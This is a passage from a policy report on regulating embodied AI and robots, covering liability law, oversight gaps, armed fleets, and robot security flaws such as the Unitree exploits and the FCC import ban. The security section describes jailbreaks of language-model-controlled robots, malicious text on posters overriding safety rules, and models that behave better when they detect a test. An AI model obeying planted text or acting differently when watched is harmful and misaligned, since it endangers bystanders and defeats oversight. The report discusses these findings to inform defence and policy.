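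The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made negligence easier to prove, which might have helped claims against the owner or operator, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) discusses the gaps this left and the renewed calls for a law. EU lawmakers disagree about bringing the directive back. One Green member argued, "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

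In the United States, the result would depend on the state. The visitor could sue the maker, but if she claimed the design was faulty, she would often have to show that a reasonable, safer design was possible. Courts would treat the robot as a product, but it is less settled whether they would treat software sold separately as one, which matters for the model supplier. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a product liability claim over a chatbot app go ahead. The AI LEAD Act, which two senators introduced that September, would treat AI systems as products nationwide.

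Many states also divide damages according to blame. In August 2025 a Florida jury found Tesla one-third responsible for a fatal crash involving its driver-assistance software, and the driver two-thirds. Tesla's share of the $129 million in compensation was about $43 million. But the jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which the EU directive does not provide for, so an American victim can get either much less or much more than a European one.

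Car law offers two ways to simplify such cases. In Germany, the registered keeper of a highly automated car is strictly liable for injuries. Perlo and colleagues object that this rule overlooks the maker, the company that updates the software and the operator. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 instead makes one company, named in advance, responsible for the car while it drives itself. The British approach looks better for home robots, because an injured visitor would know whom to sue, whether the software or a remote operator had been in control.

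### What public oversight misses

Perlo and colleagues divide the risks of embodied AI into four kinds and compare them with US, EU and UK rules. Most of the rules they found concern physical harm and personal data.

| Kind of risk | Example | Existing rules | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | Someone tricks a robot into attacking a person | EU machinery rules; drone and driverless-car rules in all three places | Certification of robots that move freely between homes, shops and streets |
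| Informational | A robot records everyone in a house | EU and British data protection law | How bystanders can refuse, and who controls the recordings |
| Economic | Workers lose jobs while owners get richer | Limited job protections, such as the American law on notice of mass layoffs | Preparing for large job losses and sharing the gains |
| Social | A robot discriminates, or its owner becomes dependent on it | Some rules on automated decisions; voluntary standards on bias and transparency | Emotional attachment, and appeals against a robot's decision |

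Data protection law shows how rules written for software can fail with robots. EU and British law generally give people a right to human review when a computer alone makes an important decision about them. That review may come too late for someone whom a security robot stops at a hospital door, while a rejected loan applicant can wait for it.

Perlo and colleagues published their analysis before the EU's 2026 amendment, which should resolve some of the overlap they criticise. They also see a contradiction between the Machinery Regulation, which requires companies to keep records for one year, and the AI Act, which requires at least six months. That seems too harsh, because a company that keeps records for a year satisfies both. Their complaint about correction is stronger, because the Machinery Regulation doesn't specify who should monitor a robot, or whether correcting it means steering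 it in the moment or sending it a new model.

The rules also differ within the United Kingdom. The Northern Ireland Assembly confirms that the EU Machinery Regulation applies in Northern Ireland. According to CMS's *Transposition Time*, Northern Ireland must also adopt the new liability rules. A robot for sale in Belfast may therefore have to meet requirements that don't apply to the same robot in Liverpool.

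### Could governments respond in time?

Liu divides governance lag into three delays. Observational lag is the time before authorities can see what robots are doing, institutional lag is the time before they act on it, and distributive lag is the time before help reaches the people affected. He counts an action only if it changes something, as a new legal duty or a funded programme does and the announcement of a consultation does not.

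Suppose it takes a year to collect reliable data, 18 months to complete a review and another year to pay for retraining. If annual humanoid shipments doubled every eleven months, as IDC's forecast implies, they would grow about fourteenfold in those three and a half years.

Liu proposes four remedies. Large users and suppliers would regularly report where robots work and how jobs change. Each company that supplies or uses the system would be responsible for the decisions it controls, and records would link the model version to the workplace. When certain numbers crossed a threshold, the government would have to act, and adjustment funds would start paying automatically.

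Reporting can work when the event is easy to identify. Since 2021, companies have had to report crashes involving automated driving to the American road safety agency. But the reports don't give the miles driven, so they can't show which company's cars are safer. Liu avoids this problem by asking for robots' operating hours as well.

Companies are less forthcoming about jobs. In March 2025 New York State began asking employers that announce mass layoffs whether automation was a reason. Employers filed hundreds of notices in the first few months, and none of them said yes. A US Senate bill from November 2025 would require large companies to report layoffs caused by AI, but it would also rely on employers to give their own reasons. It would be better to have companies report the hours worked by people and by robots, because an auditor can check those without guessing at the employer's motives.

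For a warehouse, Liu suggests a review if robots' operating hours rise by more than 20 per cent in a year while workers' hours on the affected tasks fall by more than 10 per cent. He also suggests one if a single platform controls more than half of the automated work in a region. He offers these numbers only as illustrations, and the first trigger is easy to avoid. A company that increased robot hours by 19 per cent a year and cut worker hours by 9 per cent a year would never reach it, yet after three years its robot hours would be up 69 per cent and its worker hours down 25 per cent.

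The trigger would also miss a growing warehouse that doubled its output with the same staff, and it could go off at a tiny one that went from ten robots to thirteen during a bad year for sales. Cumulative limits over several years, a minimum fleet size and a measure of worker hours per parcel would fix most of these problems.

American unemployment insurance shows how automatic triggers can work and how they can fail. Extra weeks of benefits start when a state's unemployment is high and well above its level in the previous two years. After the 2008 financial crisis, unemployment stayed high for so long that it was no longer well above that level, and states risked losing the extra benefits. In 2010 Congress let them compare with the previous three years instead. Robot triggers would probably need similar changes, so the law should specify who can make them and how quickly.

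### Who may command the robots?

Laws that restrain armed force mostly rest on the assumption that using it takes many people. The EU's machinery rules exempt robots designed for the military or police, and its AI Act exempts military uses. A 2023 Pentagon directive requires autonomous weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't ban such weapons, and a defence secretary can rewrite it without asking Congress. The UN talks on autonomous weapons have not yet produced a treaty.

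The US Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 generally stops the army from enforcing the law at home, but the Insurrection Act lets the president send troops to deal with serious unrest. A president who abused that exception would still need soldiers to obey. With an army of robots, the wording of the exception would matter much more. Congress could require that it or a court approve any use of the robots against civilians.

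Rules for police robots are mostly local. In 2016 police in Dallas killed a gunman with a bomb carried by a remote-controlled robot. San Francisco's supervisors voted in November 2022 to let police use robots for deadly force, then reversed the decision a week later after protests. California requires police to get approval from elected officials before buying "remotely piloted" ground vehicles and drones, and to report each year on their use. An autonomous robot might fall outside that wording because nobody pilots it. A bill in Massachusetts would ban most people from putting weapons on robots, with exceptions including the military.

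Many American states also ban private armies. In 1886 the Supreme Court upheld an Illinois law that stopped any unauthorised "body of men" from drilling or parading with arms. That wording does not cover one owner with 3,000 robots. Gun laws would still apply, and federal law forbids arming a drone without permission, but these rules are about weapons, so an owner could lawfully assemble a huge fleet of unarmed humanoids capable of picking up guns later.

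A licence for large fleets would close part of this gap. Basing the limit on how much force the robots could use together would make more sense than counting them, since a simple count could cover 10,000 robot lawnmowers but not a hundred armed machines. The licence should apply to whoever can send commands or updates to the whole fleet, because a limit on ownership would not restrain a maker that can change the behaviour of a million robots it has already sold. It could also require several people to approve those commands or updates.

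### The case against early rules

The EU's experience supports the argument that governments should wait. The EU postponed its high-risk AI rules partly because the technical standards were late, which had left companies facing a deadline without detailed guidance on how to comply. It also acknowledged that compliance had become a heavier burden than expected.

Liability can also shrink an industry. American makers delivered nearly 18,000 small aircraft in 1978 and fewer than 1,000 in 1994. They blamed lawsuits, some over planes that were decades old, and in 1994 Congress barred most claims over small planes more than 18 years old. Recessions and other costs also contributed, so it is hard to say how much the lawsuits mattered. Perlo and colleagues worry that uncertainty in the courts could similarly deter companies from making useful robots.

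Early rules could also help the largest companies. If certifying a robot model costs $5 million, that adds $500 per robot for a company that sells 10,000, but $5,000 per robot for a company that sells 1,000. Rules meant to protect the public could then leave a few firms in control of the market. Companies in the United States also complain about following different AI laws in different states. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge some of those laws in court.

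Delay can also lead to more deaths if using robots is safer than having people do the same work. Amazon's robotic warehouses had fewer severe injuries than its other warehouses, but more minor ones.

But if lawmakers wait until a technology's effects are known, people will already depend on it and it will be harder to change. Liu cites this problem, known as the Collingridge dilemma after the scholar who described it in 1980. It is less severe for some rules than for others. Incident reports and records of software versions cost little and provide evidence for better rules later. Detailed requirements for household chores can wait until more robots do them, because a government can tighten the rules after the first accidents. Limits on armed fleets are more urgent, since whoever commanded such a fleet might be able to stop a parliament from passing them.

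## What would security rules have to cover?

Security rules would have to cover everything that can change what a robot does: its software, its wireless and internet connections, its AI model, the people who can control it remotely, and the companies that supply its parts and updates. Researchers have found serious weaknesses in each. The European Union now requires manufacturers to report security flaws in most products that contain software, and will soon require them to fix those flaws. The United States has banned most new foreign-made mobile robots, whether or not they are secure.

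### When a hacked computer can move

Someone who breaks into a robot can make it hit a person, and an injury can't be restored from a backup the way deleted laptop files sometimes can. In 2024 strangers took over robot vacuum cleaners in several American cities and shouted racist abuse through the speakers. In Los Angeles they used one to chase a family's dog. A hacked humanoid strong enough to lift a patient could do much more harm than a vacuum cleaner.

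A robot also carries its cameras and microphones from room to room. Perlo and colleagues warn that people with access to the recordings could track someone's movements around the clock and use what they learned to silence critics. In early 2026 a flaw in home robots exposed live video, sound and detailed floor plans from thousands of homes, perhaps as many as 7,000, according to K&L Gates' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026).

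Robots that share a model or an update can also fail together. Suppose a hospital has 50 robots, each out of order 2 per cent of the time. If they break down independently, the chance that ten or more are out at once is about one in 20 million. A bad update could stop all 50 at the same time, including any spares. This can happen without an attack. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and grounded flights around the world.

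### Software, wireless links and the cloud

In September 2025 the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in the wireless set-up of two humanoids and two four-legged robots made by Unitree. An attacker within Bluetooth range could take complete control of a robot, which could then infect others nearby. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) calls it the first major public exploit of a commercial humanoid that the magazine knew of. The researchers' published demonstration only restarted a robot, and no one had seen an infection spread between robots.

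INCIBE's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), an entry in a Spanish database of security flaws, rates the flaw's severity at 7.3 out of 10. According to the entry, one mistake affected such different machines because all Unitree models use software derived from the same code.

Makris and Finisterre had told Unitree about the flaws in May, but the company stopped replying in July. Nine days after the two went public, Unitree said it had finished most of the fixes. Police in Nottinghamshire, England, were testing one of the affected models, and Makris said the police had ignored his attempts to warn them.

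In *Skynet Starter Kit*, a conference talk later in 2025, Qu, Xu and Xiao reported that a flaw in Unitree's cloud service let them take over any G1 humanoid connected to the internet. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Unitree closed a route through its cloud that gave access to other people's robots. But in August another researcher, Olivier Laflamme, disclosed two more ways to take control of a G1, and owners could not confirm which software version, if any, fixed them.

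Unitree's record is poor, but these cases don't show that its robots are less secure than other companies'. Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, founder of the robot security company Alias Robotics, told IEEE Spectrum that researchers concentrate on Unitree mainly because its robots are available and affordable. Few researchers can buy an Atlas or a Figure robot to take apart.

### An AI model that obeys the wrong person

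A robot with flawless software can still be dangerous if its AI model accepts a harmful order. In 2024 Alexander Robey and four colleagues tested three systems that took instructions through a language model: a simulated self-driving car, a wheeled research robot and a Unitree robot dog. They got past the safeguards of all three, often with a 100 per cent success rate. Perlo and colleagues, who later included Robey, conclude that robots inherit this weakness from the language models that control them, and that someone could exploit it to cause a deliberate collision or set off explosives.

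Robey's team could give the robots instructions directly, which a passer-by usually can't. But a robot also reads the text around it. Alt and colleagues describe trials with real robots in which researchers put malicious text on posters and bags. The text could override the robots' safety rules, and it worked in different light and from different distances and angles. A robot that delivers parcels will pass thousands of signs, and its model has to treat the words on them as information about the street, not as orders.

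Teaching the model to refuse is harder for a robot than for a chatbot. Alt and colleagues report that safety training done with text carries over poorly to images, and that models that recognise a danger in the abstract often fail to act safely in a real scene. Whether an instruction is safe can also depend on the surroundings, since "Put the knife on the table" is harmless unless a toddler is sitting there.

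### Remote operators and suppliers

An attacker may be able to take the place of a robot's remote operator. In 2015, researchers at the University of Washington attacked their own remote-controlled surgical robot while people used it to move rubber blocks around a pegboard. The researchers could delay or override the operator's commands, or make the robot useless by repeatedly triggering its emergency stop.

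The operators themselves may misuse their access. Reuters reported in 2023 that Tesla employees had shared private videos from customers' cars. A person who remotely supervises a robot's chores sees the inside of a home, so rules should limit when that person can connect and require a light on the robot that shows when someone is watching.

A fleet can also overwhelm the remote staff who support it. In December 2025 a power cut turned off traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's driverless taxis crossed more than 7,000 junctions without working lights that day, but they sometimes waited for remote staff to confirm that it was safe to cross. Requests arrived faster than staff could answer them, and the stationary taxis added to the traffic jams.

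Suppliers have the deepest access. Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025) describes a hidden way into an older Unitree robot dog. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House of Representatives committee on China, called the backdoor intentional. Unitree said its newer models were unaffected. Makris, who found the backdoor, said he couldn't tell whether Unitree's flaws were deliberate or the result of sloppy work, and that "both answers are equally bad". Mayoral-Vilches separately found that Unitree robots sent data to servers in China without notifying their owners. The data could have included sound, video and maps, but the undisclosed collection doesn't prove that a government used the data.

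### Defences and their costs

| Defence | Protects against | Cost | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed updates | Software from strangers | Owners lose some freedom to modify their robots | A thief steals the signing key, or the maker is the attacker |
| Independent stop control | A hijacked or faulty controller | A second computer with its own sensors | A two-legged robot falls if the stop cuts its power |
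| Force and speed limits outside the AI model | Harmful or planted instructions | Slower work | Knives, hot liquids and medicines |
| Operation without the cloud | Cloud flaws, outages and spying | More expensive chips or a weaker model | The maker can't quickly fix or stop the fleet |
| Staged updates | Faulty updates | Delay | Urgent repairs, and faults timed to appear later |
| Logs and incident reports | The same failure happening twice | Storage and some loss of privacy | The first victim |

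A signed update carries a code that only the holder of the maker's secret key can produce, and the robot rejects any software without it. Signing updates is cheap and ought to be compulsory, but it also locks out owners who want to repair a flaw the maker has ignored. Mayoral-Vilches advised Unitree owners to turn off Bluetooth and use an isolated network, and added, "You need to hack the robot to secure it for real." The law could require companies to hand over the means of updating a robot when they stop supporting it.

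Limits on force and speed work best in a simple controller that the AI model can't change. Kinetic energy grows with the square of speed, so a 60-kilogram robot carries 30 joules at one metre per second and 7.5 at half that speed, though it then takes twice as long to cross a room. Collision limits don't prevent every harm. Alt and colleagues give the example of a slow, gentle robot handing a knife to a toddler.

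Stop controls are hardest to design for walking robots, which fall when they lose power and may land on the person who pressed the button. If the power stays on, the robot still has to be kept balanced, and an attacker may control the computer that normally does this. The safest solution is a separate controller that can only lower the robot into a crouch and then switch it off, though crouching takes a second or two and requires working joints.

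A remote stop for the whole fleet would help in an emergency, but anyone who stole access to it could immobilise every robot in a country's hospitals. Without a remote link, someone has to visit each machine. If 1,000 technicians each reached ten robots a day, they would need 100 days to reach a million. Alt and colleagues recognise that permanent connections create security and privacy risks, but that robots without them are slow to correct. A reasonable compromise is a robot that works offline, connects briefly to check for signed updates and stop orders, and slows down or parks itself if it hasn't connected for several days.

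Staged updates are easier to justify. Suppose an update has a fault that causes one injury per 100,000 hours of operation. If the maker first sends it to 10,000 robots that work nonstop for a day, they will run for 240,000 hours, with a 91 per cent chance of at least one injury that reveals the fault. If the maker sends it to a million robots at once, it can expect about 240 injuries on the first day. But when an infection is already spreading between robots, each day of a staged rollout leaves most of the fleet exposed, so makers need a faster procedure for security repairs.

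### Convergent Robotics

There is no reliable fix yet for the AI model's obedience, which is one reason Alt and colleagues founded Convergent Robotics in 2026. The laboratory plans to attack leading robot models on real machines in realistic situations and use the failures to develop defences. It wants to find out how to define safe behaviour in settings such as a kitchen with a child in it, how to check whether a robot meets that definition, and how to understand and control the model's decisions fast enough to intervene.

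The founders insist on testing with real robots because a model may detect that it is in a simulation and behave better there than it would at work. Language models have already shown signs of detecting when they are being tested. But physical tests are slow and expensive, and some dangerous situations are unethical to stage. Safety can also make a robot less useful. In IS-Bench, a benchmark the founders cite, models that had to reason about safety acted more safely but completed considerably fewer tasks.

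They say they would be less convinced that robots need special safety methods if good physical skills emerged from training on text alone. The recent success of general language models at controlling robots is slight evidence that this can happen, but those models also learned from images and possibly from robot data. The laboratory has a programme but has not yet published any experiments. It intends to work directly with robot companies, so much will depend on whether those companies let outsiders test their newest models and report the results.

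### What the EU Cyber Resilience Act requires

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which became law in 2024, covers most products that contain software and connect to a device or network. It excludes cars, medical devices and products made only for defence or national security, which fall under other rules. Its requirements take effect in two stages.

Since 11 September 2026, a manufacturer that learns of attackers using a flaw in its product must warn the authorities within 24 hours and give more detail within 72. It must send a final report within 14 days of having a fix. For severe security incidents, the first two deadlines are the same, and the final report is due a month later. These duties also apply to products already on the market.

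From 11 December 2027, manufacturers must design new products to be secure, sell them without known exploitable flaws, list their main software components and repair flaws without delay. They must provide free security updates for as long as people can be expected to use the product, normally at least five years. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

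The later duties would have helped most in the Unitree case, because they will require companies to have a working process for handling warnings like Makris and Finisterre's. The 24-hour rule would not have applied in May 2025, since it covers flaws that attackers are already using, and the two researchers had only reported a flaw. Most manufacturers will assess their own products. That may be enough for a small vacuum cleaner, but an outside test seems worth the cost for a machine that can lift a person.

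The act is much better suited to faulty code than to a model that can be tricked. Its definition of a vulnerability is probably broad enough to include a robot that follows instructions on a planted sign, but a manufacturer can't fix this with an ordinary patch. Force limits and stop controls, which the EU's machinery rules cover, would still have to contain the damage.

### The American ban on foreign robots

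On 28 July 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) added "foreign-produced advanced robotic devices" to its Covered List of equipment that poses an unacceptable security risk. Companies need the commission's approval to import or sell most electronic devices in the United States, and equipment on the list can't get it. The FCC (2026) cited dependence on foreign suppliers and the danger that hostile actors could take control of robots or use them to spy on Americans.

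The ban covers mobile robots above 4.4 pounds (two kilograms) that have sensors, a network connection and controlling software. That includes humanoids, warehouse carts and many robot vacuum cleaners, but not fixed factory arms. Sidley's *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026) explains that a robot counts as foreign unless its maker builds it in the United States and American parts make up more than 65 per cent of the cost of its components. That threshold rises to 75 per cent in 2029. Parts from allied countries don't count as American, so an American company's robot can be classed as foreign if its motors and gears are mostly imported.

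The ban affects only new models. Shops can go on selling models that already have approval, and the FCC says the ban doesn't restrict federal agencies. Congress may deal with that gap. *US eyes ban on Chinese humanoid robots as US-China tech rivalry intensifies* (Chen, 2026) reports that a defence bill passed by the House in July would stop the military from using Chinese-made robots. The bill would also have the Pentagon begin to determine whether to ban them nationwide, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Effort to Ban Chinese Robots Moves Forward in House-Passed NDAA* (2026). That provision comes from Moolenaar's GUARD Act, a separate bill that would automatically restrict Chinese humanoids and four-legged robots if agencies didn't review them within a year, according to IANS's *US lawmakers target Chinese robots over security fears* (2026).

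The government's evidence consists largely of the cases described above: the exposed home robots, the flaw that could spread between Unitree machines, and the hidden access to the older robot dog. These cases are good evidence that connected robots can be dangerously insecure, but they don't show that a foreign government has used one against Americans or that robots built in the United States are safer. The best argument for considering where a robot was made is that whoever controls its updates can change it after the sale, and China's government can legally compel companies to cooperate with its intelligence services.

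Beijing accused the United States of protectionism, according to AP's *US bans foreign-made humanoid robots, targeting China over national security* (2026). A Morningstar analyst said in an AP report carried by ABC News that the ban protects American developers from price competition and won't slow China's humanoid industry much. Even supporters partly agree. Alden, in *Did the FCC just ban foreign robots*, calls the ban mainly a security measure but also welcomes it as industrial policy, because no American company could profitably become a cheap alternative to Unitree while competing with subsidised Chinese production. Moolenaar also made both the security and industrial arguments when he introduced his bill, according to Ripon Advance's *GUARD Act offered by Moolenaar, Obernolte targets robot imports* (2026).

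The details support the charge of protectionism. Makers can ask the Department of War for an exemption, but they must state how many people they will hire and how many square feet of factory they will add in the United States. Neither commitment makes a robot harder to hack. The first robots to get an exemption, in September, were four lawn mowers from the Swedish company Husqvarna, according to Vacuum Wars' *FCC Grants First Conditional Approvals for Foreign-Produced Robots* (2026). A Chinese-owned company could avoid the ban by building robots in Ohio from American parts, even if engineers in China wrote the updates. Under a rule aimed at security, regulators would test every robot and check who holds the signing keys for its updates.

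The ban could also make existing robots less secure. FCC rules would have barred security patches even for robots approved earlier. The FCC waived that restriction the same day, but has guaranteed the waiver only until 1 January 2029. If it expires, an American laboratory could still be using a G1 bought this year after the robot's maker had lost permission to patch its software.
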